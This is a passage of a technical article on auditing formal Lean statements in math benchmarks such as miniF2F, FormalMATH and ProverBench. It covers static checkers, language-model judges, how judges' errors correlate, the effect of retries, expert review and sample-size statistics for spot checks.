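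An easy item is not necessarily flawed. One miniF2F problem defines an operation a ∗ b as aᵇ + bᵃ and requires a proof that 2 ∗ 6 = 100. Harmonic's version omits the operation and requires only a proof that 2⁶ + 6² = 100, but the original was almost as easy, and a tactic might solve both. The test also misses weakened items whose shortcut takes some thought, such as choosing p = 1 in the exercise on groups of order 312. A flag is a reason to compare the statement with its source before deciding whether to remove it.

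### What static checkers found in released benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues combined several of these tests with checks for Lean's arithmetic hazards and ran them on published benchmarks. Their static checkers are programs that examine a statement without needing a full proof of it. When a checker finds a division a / b, for example, it uses Lean's tactics to try to prove from the assumptions that b is not zero. For a natural-number subtraction a − b, it tries to prove that b is at most a. If the proof succeeds, the expression is safe; otherwise, the checker flags it.

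Using proof tactics to check for a condition such as b ≠ 0 is better than searching the text for it, because the tactics can also deduce it from 0 < b. But they confirm only about 60% of the conditions that hold, so many findings are false alarms. A finding counts as certified if it includes a machine-checkable result, such as a counterexample or a contradiction between assumptions.

The checkers ran on 13 released variants of five benchmarks, with 10,318 entries in total. They produced 4,833 findings, of which 398 were certified.

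| Benchmark | Variants | Entries | Findings | Certified | Counterexamples | Axioms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FormalMATH | 2 | 5,985 | 3,463 | 147 | 56 | 0 |
| miniF2F | 7 | 3,166 | 773 | 36 | 11 | 0 |
| ProofNet | 2 | 742 | 149 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| ProverBench | 1 | 325 | 370 | 208 | 5 | 199 |
| CombiBench | 1 | 100 | 78 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 10,318 | 4,833 | 398 | 79 | 199 |

Most of the 4,833 findings are only warnings, and one statement can produce several, so dividing them by the 10,318 entries to get 47% does not give the share of flawed problems. The entries also overlap. miniF2F has 488 problems but contributes 3,166 entries, because seven versions of it are in circulation. Two of those versions contain the same formal statements divided into different subsets, so each of their 74 findings appears twice. The smaller FormalMATH variant is a selection of 425 problems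 from the larger one.

The certified findings also need careful interpretation, since half of them are axioms in ProverBench. An axiom in Lean is a statement that the file's author asserts without proof. One example from the audit states that if a > −1, then −a/(1 + a) > −1. This is true, so the certificate shows only that the file assumes it, not that the item is unprovable or vacuous. Including the axiom is still a serious fault, because a prover can cite it instead of proving anything. But counting the axioms as false statements would badly misrepresent the benchmark. ProverBench has 208 certified findings for 325 problems, and only 9 of those findings are not axioms.

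The number of warnings is also a poor guide to whether a benchmark has improved. An early version of one Lean 4 port of miniF2F had 79 findings, 13 of them certified, including 5 counterexamples. A later version with corrected statements had 135 findings, but only 6 were certified and none was a counterexample.

The FormalMATH result is the most informative about filtering, because all 5,560 items in the full release had already passed the negation test and review by models and people. The checkers still produced 141 certified findings, 55 of them counterexamples. A counterexample disproves a statement, so the negation test was meant to catch these 55, but a language-model prover missed them and a search through small values found them. The other 86 are presumably mostly vacuous items, which a negation test cannot detect. If each counterexample belongs to a different item, they affect about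 1% of the items. The true share of false statements could be higher, since the search covers only claims that Lean can settle by computation or simple tactics.

### Using a model to clear false alarms

The uncertified warnings need sorting because some of them flag safe code. Tactics often miss a condition built into a variable's type, for instance when a file defines a type of positive real numbers and then divides by one of them. A language model can read the surrounding code and recognize that the division is safe. Ammanamanchi and colleagues used GPT-5.2 this way on ProverBench, which reduced the warnings from 427 to 277.

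| Warning | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Division by zero | 187 | 142 |
| Natural-number subtraction | 89 | 52 |
| Square roots, logarithms and similar functions | 151 | 83 |
| Total | 427 | 277 |

The 427 warnings and the larger audit's 370 ProverBench findings come from different counts. The larger audit reported 7 subtraction warnings for ProverBench, compared with 89 here, so the two sets of figures should not be combined.

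Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that the filtering kept every problem they had confirmed as real, but their own test of the model, GPT-5.2, makes this hard to accept as a general result. They labeled 55 ProverBench warnings by hand; 42 were real and 13 were false alarms. GPT-5.2 dismissed 7 of the 42 real ones. It classified 82% of the warnings correctly, but calling every warning real would have been correct for 76%.

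If the 55 labeled warnings are typical, about 326 of the original 427 were real, so the model's filter, which kept 277, would have dismissed at least 49 real ones. The labeled set is small and may not be representative, but the estimate is a good reason to have someone check a sample of the dismissed warnings. The counterexample, vacuity and axiom findings bypass this filter.

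## Using language models to judge whether a formal statement matches the problem

Counterexample searches and attempted disproofs use only the formal statement, so they cannot detect a true statement that differs from the source problem. Most pipelines use a language model to compare the two. Many first have a model translate the Lean statement back into ordinary language, a step called back-translation, and then have the same model or a different one compare the result with the source problem. Yu and colleagues chose this method because models translate Lean into prose more easily than prose into Lean.

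Back-translation can expose the error in the exercise on groups with 312 elements. The Lean version lets p be any natural number, so a careful back-translation would state that every such group has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some natural number p. The wording in the source is "for some prime p dividing its order". A judge can spot the difference by comparing the two sentences, without having to read Lean.

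Errors that come from Lean's conventions are harder to catch by back-translation. In the item about P = t² − 12t + 180, a back-translation would probably copy the formula, which would match the source exactly without revealing that Lean's subtraction stops at 0. A back-translator can also hide a mistake by accidentally correcting it. If the theorem's name suggests its intended meaning, or the model has already been given the source, the model may describe the intended theorem instead of the one in the file.

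### Unanimous judges and separate gates

For FormalMATH, Yu and colleagues used several general-purpose models as judges, including o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model translated the Lean statement back into natural language, compared the translation with the original problem, and labeled the statement "aligned" or "misaligned". A single "misaligned" label removed the statement. This step removed far more statements than any other in the pipeline. While 92.4% of the statements compiled, only 32.7% remained after this step. Human experts still rejected more than a quarter of the statements that reached them.

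The judges were unanimous on about 30% of high-school competition problems but on only 4.63% of those from HARDMath, a collection of harder applied mathematics problems. The translations of the harder problems may have been worse, or the judges may have made more mistakes on them. The vote counts alone are not enough to tell which.

Requiring every judge to approve a formal statement keeps out more unfaithful statements but also rejects more faithful ones. If each judge wrongly rejects 10% of faithful statements, and the judges err independently, a panel of two rejects 19% of them and a panel of six rejects 47%.

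Yang and colleagues used a more elaborate design to make provisional Lean versions of the 398 research theorems in TCSAlgBench. A GPT-5.5 agent writes the Lean statement, and a separate call to GPT-5.5 back-translates it without seeing the source problem. The statement then has to pass two gates:

- **Consistency.** The jurors compare the source problem with the back-translation, checking assumptions, quantifiers, conclusions, bounds and boundary cases. They do not see the Lean code.
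- **Degeneracy.** The jurors see the source problem and the Lean code. They look for contradictory assumptions, trivial choices that satisfy the statement, and junk values.

The consistency jurors do not see the code, so they must judge the content of the statement and cannot rely on familiar-looking names. Without the code, they also cannot detect most junk values, which is why the degeneracy jurors need it.

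Each gate has six jurors, three running GPT-5.5 and three running Opus 4.8, and no juror sees another's vote. To pass, a statement needs at least two yes votes from each model family at both gates. A failed call counts as a no. If each juror independently accepts a faithful statement 90% of the time, the statement passes one gate about 94% of the time. Requiring all six votes would lower that to 53%.

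The pipeline's rule for redrawing votes favors acceptance. When exactly one family falls a single vote short at a gate, the pipeline draws three new votes from that family and keeps whichever panel has more yes votes. It does not redraw when a family passes by a single vote. Suppose again that jurors vote independently, and that each has a 20% chance of accepting some unfaithful statement. The statement would pass the gate 1.1% of the time without the redraw and 1.9% with it. Both rates are low mainly because they assume independence, which is doubtful for three jurors running the same model.

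If a statement fails, the agent receives the jurors' objections and revises its best candidate so far. It ranks candidates by the number of gates passed, then by total yes votes. The agent stops when a statement passes or after five rounds. Yang and colleagues kept 221 statements and describe them as provisional because experts have not validated them.

### Comparing judges with human readers

Automated and human judgments differ sharply on miniF2F. *Herald* (2024) introduced a model that translates mathematics into Lean and reported a 96.7% success rate on the miniF2F test problems, according to an automated judge. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) ran a similar judge on Herald's translations and got 97.5%, but Lean experts accepted only 62.7%.

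The two percentages measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't mean that the judge passed about 35 bad translations in every hundred. Under Herald's protocol, the model writes 128 translations of each problem. The pipeline compiles them, back-translates those that compile and compares each result with the source. The problem counts as a success if any of the 128 passes. The human experts read only the first translation that compiled. If that translation is wrong but a later one is right, the problem can count as a failure in the human evaluation and a success in the automated one, even though both judgments are correct.

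Ospanov and colleagues also ran the comparison with a single translation per problem, so that the judge and the humans were rating the same text. These are the results for the original miniF2F test problems:

| Translator | Judge, 1 translation | Humans, 1 translation | Judge, any of 128 | Humans, first of 128 to compile |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Herald | 49.6% | 55.3% | 97.5% | 62.7% |
| Kimina | 58.6% | 88.1% | 98.4% | 90.6% |

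With one translation, the judge was stricter than the humans in seven of the eight comparisons that Ospanov and colleagues made for these two translators. The comparisons covered the test and validation problems in two versions of miniF2F. For Kimina's test translations, the judge must have rejected at least a third of those that the humans considered faithful.

Ospanov and colleagues suggest that the judge hallucinates more when there are many samples and is more conservative when there is one. But the judge sees one translation at a time, so the number of samples should not affect its behavior. The counting rule is a simpler explanation. A judge that passes about half of single translations will pass nearly every problem when given 128 different translations of each. The human figures rise much less because extra translations help only when the earlier ones fail to compile.

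The judge may still be too lenient in many cases. Ospanov and colleagues found that it often dismissed small discrepancies that significantly changed a statement's meaning. Measuring its error rate would require humans to read the translations it accepted, since the 35-point gap is not that rate.

In *CriticLean*, Peng, Yao, Ma and colleagues (2025) measured judges' errors more directly. They assembled 500 pairs of source problems and Lean statements, half of them correct, and asked models to identify the correct ones.

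| Judge | Incorrect pairs passed | Correct pairs rejected |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 60.0% | 4.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.8% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained as a critic | 14.4% | 11.6% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of the judges for FormalMATH, and in this test it passed almost half of the incorrect pairs. The judges may be less accurate than these figures suggest, since 50 of the 250 incorrect statements did not compile and should have been easy to reject. If Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected all 50, it passed 43 of the other 200, or 21.5%. The critic that Peng and colleagues trained passed the fewest incorrect pairs of the four, but it also rejected the most correct ones.

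### Judges that report too many errors

Ammanamanchi and colleagues found the opposite tendency when they asked models to look for specific errors. They collected 92 problems with known labels from FormalMATH, ProofNet, ProverBench and CombiBench. For each problem, a model received the source and the Lean statement and answered six separate yes-or-no questions, each about one type of error, for a total of 552 answers. A "yes" meant that the model reported an error.

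GPT-5.2 reported 91% of the real errors (a recall of 0.91), but only about a quarter of its reports were correct (a precision of 0.24). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a recall of 0.87 and a precision of 0.30.

These figures and the models' overall accuracy imply that "yes" was the right answer to only about 80 of the 552 questions. A program that always answered "no" would have been right about 85% of the time, compared with 54.6% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 would be a poor final judge on this test but could be a useful first screen because it misses few errors. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using models this way and leaving the final decision to people.

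The test may understate the models' ability to recognize flawed items. The instructions require a model to answer "no" if the statement's error is of a different type from the one asked about. For example, the item about 1/2 < n/9 counts as a definition mismatch, so a model that detects the rounding but labels it a specification error is scored as raising a false alarm. With about 80 errors across 92 problems, many of the false alarms may have been on items that were flawed.

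The models were much better at detecting some types of error than others. GPT-5.2's F1 score was 0.54 for definition mismatches but only 0.15 for formalization errors, which include contradictory assumptions and wrong logical connectives. It scored lower only on errors in the source problem itself. A model is therefore a poor substitute for Lean's test for contradictions.

### Checking a two-judge rule

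*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) studied a stricter rule with newer judges. The researchers took 227 statements from four university textbooks on analysis, topology and algebra, and had eight systems translate them into Lean. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each source with its Lean statement, without back-translation, and graded the match from 0 to 10. The rule accepts a statement if it compiles and both judges give it at least 9.

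People then checked the rule on two systems. One was Zhang and colleagues' own agent, which uses GPT-5.2 with tools for drafting, searching Mathlib and compiling. The other was Aristotle, a formal reasoning system from Harmonic, which they ran on 60 randomly chosen statements, with one output missing.

| Statements reviewed | Human verdict agreed with the rule |
|---|---:|
| Agent: sample of accepted statements | 67 of 70 (95.7%) |
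| Agent: all rejected statements that compiled | 54 of 67 (80.6%) |
| Aristotle: accepted statements | 44 of 46 (95.7%) |
| Aristotle: rejected statements | 10 of 13 (76.9%) |

On the Aristotle sample, the rule agreed with the majority of reviewers in 54 of 59 cases, compared with 45 for LeanScorer, an older automated scorer. The rule's acceptances were more reliable than its rejections. Six of the 13 Aristotle statements it rejected had failed to compile, and the reviewers confirmed only four of the other seven rejections.

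One rejected statement shows why Lean code is hard to read even for a capable judge. The source states that a matrix group, meaning a nonempty set of real n × n matrices closed under products and inverses, contains the identity matrix. The term "matrix group" implies that every member has an inverse. But Mathlib assigns the junk value 0 to the inverse of a matrix that has none, so when n is at least 1, the set containing only the zero matrix satisfies the Lean assumptions but does not contain the identity. GPT-5.2 gave the translation 6 out of 10 and Gemini gave it 10. Three human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2.

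87.2% of the agent's statements compiled, but the rule accepted only 57.7%. Most of this gap came from real translation errors, and compiler feedback was a major cause. With no tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 statements that compiled, and the rule accepted 45 of them. With compiler feedback alone, 203 compiled and the rule accepted 127. The number that compiled but failed the rule therefore rose from 9 to 76.

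In one such failure, both judges gave a 4 to a false Lean statement about when a complex function g has a logarithm. The source gives two conditions, that g is never zero and that g sends every loop in its domain to a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing zero. The Lean version of the second condition requires only that, for every loop in the domain, some loop in the complex plane can shrink to a point. It doesn't require this loop to be the image of the original one, so a constant loop always satisfies it. The statement therefore implies that every nonvanishing function has a logarithm, which is false for g(z) = z on the plane without zero.

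### When the translator is better than the judge

How often a rejection reflects a translation error depends on how good the translator is. Zhang and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which are both newer than GPT-5.2, write translations, with GPT-5.2 as the only judge. It accepted 83.3% of the statements from each model and rejected 54 compiling translations across the two. Opus 5.5, with access to Lean, and then GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed these rejections. The review attributed only 4 to translation errors, 32 to mistakes by the judge, and 11 to defects in the source statements. The other 7 could be due to either the judge or the source statements.

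This review has weaknesses. Opus 5.5 reviewed some of its own translations, and the two-stage review missed about one error in six when tested on statements that people had labeled. But some of the evidence does not depend on any reviewer: Lean proved that nine pairs of translations were equivalent, although GPT-5.2 had graded the two translations in each pair differently.

A short calculation shows how a judge's rejections can become less reliable even if the judge itself does not change. Let e be the share of compiling translations that are unfaithful, f the share of faithful translations that the judge rejects, and m the share of unfaithful ones that it accepts. The share of rejections that are real errors is then

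e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f].

Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of faithful translations and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of the translations are unfaithful, 79% of those it rejects are unfaithful. If only 1% are unfaithful, that share falls to 8%, because the judge still rejects a tenth of the faithful translations and there are few unfaithful ones to catch.

If a pipeline pairs a strong translator with an older judge, most of the items it discards may therefore be good. The losses are unlikely to be random, since the review found that GPT-5.2 tended to reject correct statements with unusual encodings. Having a stronger model or a person check a sample of the rejections would reveal this problem.

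### Repeated attempts against one judge

Many pipelines try again when the judge rejects a translation. This can recover good items, but it also gives bad ones more chances to be accepted. Suppose a translator produces only unfaithful versions of a problem, and each has an independent 3% chance of being accepted. The chance that the judge accepts at least one in n attempts is 1 − 0.97ⁿ, which is 14% for 5 attempts and about 98% for 128.

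Most translators get some problems right, so a fuller example should include both easy and hard ones. Take 50 easy problems that the translator gets right half the time and 50 hard ones that it gets right once in a hundred attempts. The judge accepts 90% of faithful translations and 3% of unfaithful ones, and the pipeline keeps the first translation that passes. On average, the results are:

| Problems | Accepted after 1 attempt | Of these, unfaithful | Accepted within 128 attempts | Of these, unfaithful |
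|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 easy | 23.3 | 0.8 | 50.0 | 1.6 |
| 50 hard | 1.9 | 1.5 | 49.7 | 38.1 |
| All 100 | 25.2 | 2.2 | 99.7 | 39.7 |

The share of accepted items that are unfaithful rises from about 9% to 40%, although the judge is as accurate on the last attempt as on the first. A faithful translation of an easy problem usually passes before an unfaithful one does, but for the hard problems the translator produces 99 unfaithful versions for every faithful one, so the first to pass is usually unfaithful. With a single attempt, nearly all the hard problems would have been excluded.

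Real attempts are not independent. A translator may repeat the same mistake, and a judge that catches it once will probably catch it again. In the extreme case where the judge always passes 3% of the problems' mistakes and always catches the rest, extra attempts add no risk. Actual pipelines fall between this extreme and full independence, and varied attempts bring them closer to independence. Revising in response to the judge's objections, as TCSAlgBench's agent does, may fix the mistake or may only produce wording that the judge accepts despite it.

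CriticLean's pipeline relies heavily on retries. In a sample of 500 problems, its critic accepted 63 on the first attempt and 264 within 200 attempts, so about three-quarters of the accepted statements came from retries. The critic clearly improved accuracy in a separate test on 50 problems. People judged 38% of single translations correct, 54% when the translator retried until the code compiled, and 84% when it retried until the critic also approved. That still leaves 16% wrong, and the error rate may be higher than this average among statements accepted only after many attempts.

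Zhang and colleagues' agent shows a similar pattern when the test it must pass is the compiler. When the agent had compiler feedback, the two-judge rule accepted 82.9% of the statements from runs of one or two steps, but only 11.5% from runs of 19 to 24 steps. Harder problems take more steps, so this doesn't prove that the retries caused the errors. The number of attempts is still a useful warning sign, and a pipeline can record it for every item with almost no extra work.

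Peng and colleagues run a second, stronger critic on the statements that the first one has accepted. They estimate that it removes 74.7% of the remaining errors. A second critic helps because the retries have selected for mistakes that the first one misses. It helps less if it misses the same mistakes.

### Judges that share blind spots

Suppose two judges each pass 10% of unfaithful statements. If their errors are independent, both pass only 1% of these statements. But their errors may be correlated, because two models may have learned the same misconception about Mathlib or may both read a Lean formula as ordinary mathematics. If the correlation is ρ, the chance that both pass an unfaithful statement is 0.01 + 0.09ρ. At ρ = 0.34, this is about 4%, four times the rate for independent errors.

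*SynthAVE* (2026) reports the correlation between judges' errors in a panel of models that check labels for online shopping. The average correlation was 0.34 for models from different families and 0.53 for models from the same family. The paper calculates a panel's effective number of independent votes as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is their average correlation. Its 21 judges had an average correlation of 0.36, so they were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes.

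Other panels of judges also lose much of their value to shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges of chatbot responses were worth 3.51 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine judges provided only two effective votes. None of these figures comes from judging Lean statements, so they may not apply exactly to that task.

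The evidence from Lean is more limited but supports the same conclusion. Across all the systems and tool settings that Zhang and colleagues tested, Gemini accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 statements that GPT-5.2 accepted, so requiring both judges to accept a statement was almost the same as using GPT-5.2 alone. In the human audit of the agent's accepted statements, a reviewer scored 72 that GPT-5.2 had passed and found 3 unfaithful. Gemini passed all 3 of these and rejected 2 of the faithful ones.

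A second judge can also add little when it is consistently more lenient than the first. *FormalScience* (2026) compares GPT-4.1-mini with a small Qwen model as judges of Lean translations. For the two strongest translators, over 95% of the judges' disagreements were cases that GPT-4.1-mini accepted and Qwen rejected. Requiring both judges to accept a translation therefore gives nearly the same results as using Qwen alone, including Qwen's mistakes.

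Giving judges different evidence may help more than adding votes. In TCSAlgBench's two gates, one panel sees a back-translation and the other sees the Lean code. Giving judges access to Lean goes further, because they can test suspected errors. In the Aristotle audit, one source statement was about convergent series, but its translation used Mathlib's `HasSum`, which for real numbers requires absolute convergence. The translation therefore left out some of the series that the source covered. Both model judges and two of the three human reviewers accepted the translation, and a later check in Lean revealed the error.

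## Review by human experts

A human expert usually makes the final decision about a formal statement by comparing the Lean code with the source problem. Wrong statements often look right at first, so reviewers need specific questions to answer. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) describes three questions for annotators: whether each formal statement matches its source sentence, whether every key claim in the source has a counterpart, and whether every symbol has a clear origin in the source, its context or a library. These annotators do not judge whether the conclusion follows, so they pass a faithful formalization of a false problem. Benchmark reviewers also have to check whether the statement is true.

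### What a reviewer looks for

The order of quantifiers ("for every" and "there exists") is easy to get wrong. Yu and colleagues give an example based on a theorem of Euler: a prime p equals x² + 3y² for some integers x and y if and only if p is 3 or leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3. The Lean version puts "there exist x and y" in front of the whole equivalence. For p = 5, a prover can then choose x = y = 0, which makes both sides false and the equivalence true. The prover no longer has to show that no x and y work for 5, as the original statement requires.

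A reviewer who finds one fault may miss others. In another example from Yu and colleagues, there are 30 students, each with at most 5 friends, and any 5 students include two who are not friends. The problem asks for the largest k such that every such arrangement includes k students with no friendships among them, and the answer is 6. Yu and colleagues point out that the Lean version omits the limit of 5 friends. But the Lean version is also true only if the largest group without friendships has exactly 6 students in every arrangement. If nobody has any friends, that group has 30 students, so the statement would still be false with the limit restored.

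Other faults are harmless. One problem concerns two different quadratics, f = x² + ax + b and g = x² + cx + d, with the same minimum value. The lowest point of each lies at a root of the other, and both graphs pass through (2012, −2012). The Lean version requires only that the two have a common lower bound, which is true of any two such quadratics. But the conditions on the roots give a²/4 − ac/2 + d = 0 and c²/4 − ac/2 + b = 0. Subtracting one from the other gives b − a²/4 = d − c²/4, so the minimum values are equal. The Lean version is therefore sound, because its other conditions already imply the one that was mistranslated.

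Reviewers also have to read the definitions behind a statement. In *Formal Conjectures*, one definition was meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, but it applied to every power of x, including those above the polynomial's degree. Those coefficients are 0, which is even, so no polynomial met the definition. The corrected version covers only the coefficients up to the degree.

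For competition problems, *Discover and Prove* (2026) also compares the formal statement with the task a human contestant faces. The statement should not give away an answer that the contestant must find, ask for only part of the proof, or supply extra assumptions.

Software can help with some of these checks. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that lets a reviewer remove an assumption from a theorem and see whether the theorem still holds. In one example, a function restricts a number x to the range from lo to hi, and a theorem claims that the result never exceeds hi if lo ≤ hi. When the reviewer removes that assumption, the tool finds a counterexample at lo = 1, hi = 0 and x = 1, where the function returns 1, which exceeds hi, so the assumption is needed. In a companion theorem, the proof still works without the assumption and the informal version never mentions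 it, so the reviewer rejects the formal statement.

### FormalMATH's expert stage

Yu and colleagues recruited 12 experts at the level of International Mathematical Olympiad medalists to check every FormalMATH statement that had passed the compiler, the model judges and the negation test. The experts kept 72.09% of the statements. The work took 22 days and cost $6.89 per statement.

The finished benchmark has 5,560 items, so the experts must have read about 7,700 statements. If each statement had one reader, each expert read about 29 per day. At $6.89 per statement read, the stage cost about $53,000, or $9.56 per statement kept.

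The rejections show that the automated gates were not enough, but the experts missed errors too. The static checkers later found statements with simple counterexamples in the release. The release also contains weakened items, including one that Yu and colleagues print as a sample. The source problem asks for a formula that approximates an integral I(x) accurately as x grows, and the answer is about 1.43/√x. The Lean version requires only that the difference between I(x) and the formula tend to 0. Since both tend to 0, the statement would remain true if 1.43 were replaced by 1,000.

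Reviewers with olympiad training may not know Lean's conventions. Yu and colleagues describe one statement as faulty because, they say, Euler's totient function, which counts the numbers up to n that share no factor with n other than 1, is undefined at n = 0. But Mathlib defines its value there as 0, and the statement excludes n = 0 anyway.

### Fifty theorems from the Annals of Mathematics

*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* describes expert review in more detail. It introduces AnnalsChallenge, a benchmark made by a team based mainly at Imperial College London. The team read the 207 papers the journal published from 2020 to mid-2026 and rated how hard each main theorem would be to state in Lean, on a scale from 1 to 5. Over ten months they formalized 50 of these theorems by hand, 47 of them rated 1 or 2.

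Mathematicians with Lean experience then reviewed each statement for wrong edge cases, missing assumptions, departures from the paper and misreadings of it. When they found a problem in the paper itself, they consulted its authors. The mathematicians found slips in two published papers. One defined a constant as the least number with a certain property when it should have been the greatest, and the other did not state that two sets had to be measurable.

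The team next ran three AI audits on every file, using Claude Fable 5, then GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, then Fable 5 again. They asked the models to find subtle errors in the statements and their definitions, and suggested testing special cases and looking for an unexpectedly short proof or disproof, which would be a sign of misformalization.

| Result of the AI audit | Papers |
|---|---:|
| Nothing of mathematical significance | 32 |
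| Assumption missing from the published theorem, making it false | 7 |
| Mistake in the team's formalization | 11 |

People checked the findings and fixed all the problems before release.

One of the missing assumptions is in a theorem about random sets by Frankston, Kahn, Narayanan and Park. Start with a finite set X and choose each element independently with probability p. Consider a property that a chosen set cannot lose when more elements are added, such as containing a particular element. Its threshold p_c is the value of p at which the random set has the property half the time. The theorem claims that there is a constant K such that, for every property of this kind,

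p_c ≤ K · q · log ℓ.

Here q is another quantity calculated from the property, and ℓ is the size of the largest set that has the property but would lose it if any element were removed.

If X has a single element and the property is that the random set contains it, the threshold is 1/2. The only set on the list is X itself, so ℓ = 1 and log ℓ = 0. The theorem then implies that 1/2 ≤ 0, whatever K is. Requiring ℓ to be at least 2 fixes the error.

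Mathematicians would hardly count the missing condition as an error in the paper, because the theorem is about large, complicated properties. But a Lean statement without the condition is false, so no prover could prove it. Experts may miss such cases because they know what the theorem is for and supply the condition without noticing. In the nine papers with slips of this kind, human review caught two and the AI audit caught the other seven.

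Formalization mistakes left 11 of the 50 statements (22%) unfaithful after expert review. If the statements based on the seven faulty theorems copied their faults, 18 (36%) needed repair. The 22% is imprecise because the sample is small, and a similar project could plausibly have a rate anywhere from 13% to 35%. The team also considered most of these theorems easy to state.

The 22% makes "checked by experts" weak evidence that a benchmark is nearly free of errors. It is not the reviewers' own miss rate, which would also depend on how many mistakes they had already fixed, and it does not show how many of the 11 mistakes would have changed a prover's result. Errors also remained in *Formal Conjectures*, which requires review by people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics. A later audit of 100 statements found at least 14 that were unfaithful.

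The AI audit seems to have removed most of the errors the reviewers missed. By October 2, 2026, outside teams had submitted accepted proofs for 40 of the 50 statements, and nobody had found another misformalization since the release.

### How often reviewers agree

Three people reviewed the Aristotle system's translations for Zhang and colleagues, without seeing each other's scores. Each pair of reviewers agreed on between 75.9% and 91.1% of the cases. Some of that agreement would be expected by chance, because most of the translations were good. Two people who each marked 80% of the items as faithful at random would agree 68% of the time.

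The measured error rate therefore depends heavily on how reviewers' verdicts are combined. Of the 46 Aristotle translations that the two-judge rule had accepted, a majority of reviewers considered 44 faithful, but only 34 satisfied every reviewer who scored them. The error rate among accepted translations is 4% under majority vote and 26% if every reviewer must agree that a translation is faithful.

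Some of the disagreement is about conventions. One translation states that the map from x to (x, 1) is injective. The map is also a homomorphism, but in Mathlib this is part of its type, so the theorem doesn't state it separately. One reviewer counted the homomorphism property as stated and the other two did not. Written conventions can settle such cases in advance. *Discover and Prove* gave its annotators a common convention favoring idiomatic Lean, partly because the style of a formal statement can affect whether a prover succeeds.

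Reviewers' strictness also varied from one set of translations to another. The reviewer who accepted the fewest Aristotle translations accepted the most from a separate set of 67 that the judges had rejected.

Careful labeling by several people still leaves mistakes. For *ReForm* (2025), six trained annotators, all active in Lean research, labeled pairs of source problems and formal statements, and a senior expert settled disagreements. *Fyan* (2026) later used 300 of these pairs to compare two automated judges. Under the original labels, only Fyan's judge was correct on 22 pairs, and only the other judge was correct on 45. After a recheck of the labels, these counts were 43 and 24. The recheck therefore changed at least 21 labels, or 7% of the sample, and put Fyan's judge ahead.

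### How large a spot check has to be

Reading a random sample is much cheaper than reading everything. If a share p of all items is flawed, the chance that n randomly chosen items contain no flaw is about (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For samples of more than about 30 items, 3/n is a good approximation. Finding even one flaw raises the limit considerably:

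| Items reviewed | Highest error rate if no flaws found | Highest error rate if one flaw found |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% |
| 40 | 7.2% | 11.3% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

The review of 40 TCSAlgBench statements found no faults, but the limit of about 7% on the fault rate means that up to 25 of the 337 unread statements could be faulty. This assumes the 40 were a random sample, while Yang and colleagues say only that they came from across the benchmark's topics. The review covered the statements in ordinary language, not the provisional Lean versions.

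The formula also assumes that reviewers notice every flaw. If they catch only half, finding no flaws in a sample of 40 is compatible with an error rate of about 14%. Given AnnalsChallenge, this is a realistic concern. A larger sample does not correct for flaws that reviewers miss, so some of the effort may be better spent on a second reading or an AI audit of the same items.

A benchmark maker can also choose the sample size based on a target error rate. Showing that the error rate is below 5% takes a sample of 59 items with no flaws, and showing that it is below 1% takes 299. But a benchmark with only 1% flawed items would fail the 59-item test 45% of the time, because the sample would contain at least one flaw. A larger sample that allows a few errors is safer.

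Reviewers can also sample separately from different groups. In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026), two of the project's Lean experts checked a model judge by each regrading 10 statements it had approved and 10 it had marked as divergent. This tests for both wrong approvals and wrong rejections, whereas a simple random sample might contain few rejections. But with only 10 approved statements, up to 26% of the judge's approvals could be wrong even if all 10 were faithful.

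### Who reviews, and when

FormalMATH had experts review only the statements that compiled and passed the model judges. If they had reviewed every statement that compiled, they would have had about three times as many to check. However, they never saw the statements the judges rejected, so they could not recover faithful ones that had been rejected by mistake.

AnnalsChallenge had experts review its statements first, then used AI to look for errors they had missed. This suits a small benchmark of difficult theorems, where discarding a statement wastes days of work. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) combines both approaches in three rounds of corrections to ProofNet. In each round, people read all the statements, ran a prover and checked whether its proofs exploited flaws in the statements, and then searched for counterexamples and contradictory assumptions.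 They found mistakes in 118 of 371 entries.

No study has compared these orders on the same set of problems, but the evidence favors running quick automated tests before expert review, then having a strong model audit the statements the experts approve, with people judging each fault it reports. Experts then spend less time on obvious errors, and the audit covers edge cases they tend to overlook.

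A second reviewer helps most when working independently. In *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026), two annotators reviewed 98 items together and reached every decision by consensus. Discussion can correct mistakes, but it leaves no record of how often the two would have disagreed. If reviewers first work separately, the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many flawed items both missed. Suppose one finds 10 flawed items, the other finds 8, and 4 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 40% of the first one's items. If the second also found about 40% of all the flawed items, there are probably about 20 in total. Together they found 14, so both missed about 6. The true number is probably higher, because a flaw that is hard for one person to see is often hard for the other.

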